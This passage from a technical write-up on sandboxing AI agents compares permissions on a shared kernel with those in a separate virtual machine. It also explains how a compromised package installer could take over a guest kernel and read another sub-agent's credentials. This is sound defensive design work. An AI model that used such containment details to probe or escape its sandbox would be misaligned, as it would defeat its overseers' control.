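| Permission | On a shared kernel | In a separate virtual machine |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator rights | Refuse | Allow, so that the agent can install system software |
| New namespaces | Refuse where possible | Allow, so that Chromium and bubblewrap can build their sandboxes |
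| `ptrace` | Refuse unless the task needs a debugger | Allow |
| Calls that a library update introduces | Review before allowing | Usually allow |
| Access to credentials | Refuse unless the task needs them | Keep the credentials outside |
| Network destinations | Limit to what the task needs | Limit just as strictly |
| Changes to a shared project | Allow, but make them reversible | Allow, but make them reversible |

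A virtual machine could let agents complete many of the tasks that sandboxing makes them fail. Losing administrator rights caused most of the drop in success in two of Davidovich and colleagues' tests, and a virtual machine could return those rights without giving the agent control of the host. gVisor offers something similar, because administrator rights inside its sandbox apply only to the sandbox's own virtual resources.

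The looser profile makes the guest kernel easier to attack, so it should not be the only protection for anything valuable. This matters most for sub-agents that share one virtual machine. If the package installer takes over the guest kernel, it can read the test runner's database password even if Landlock rules separate the two. The harness should run the two in separate virtual machines or give the test runner a password that works only on a disposable test database.
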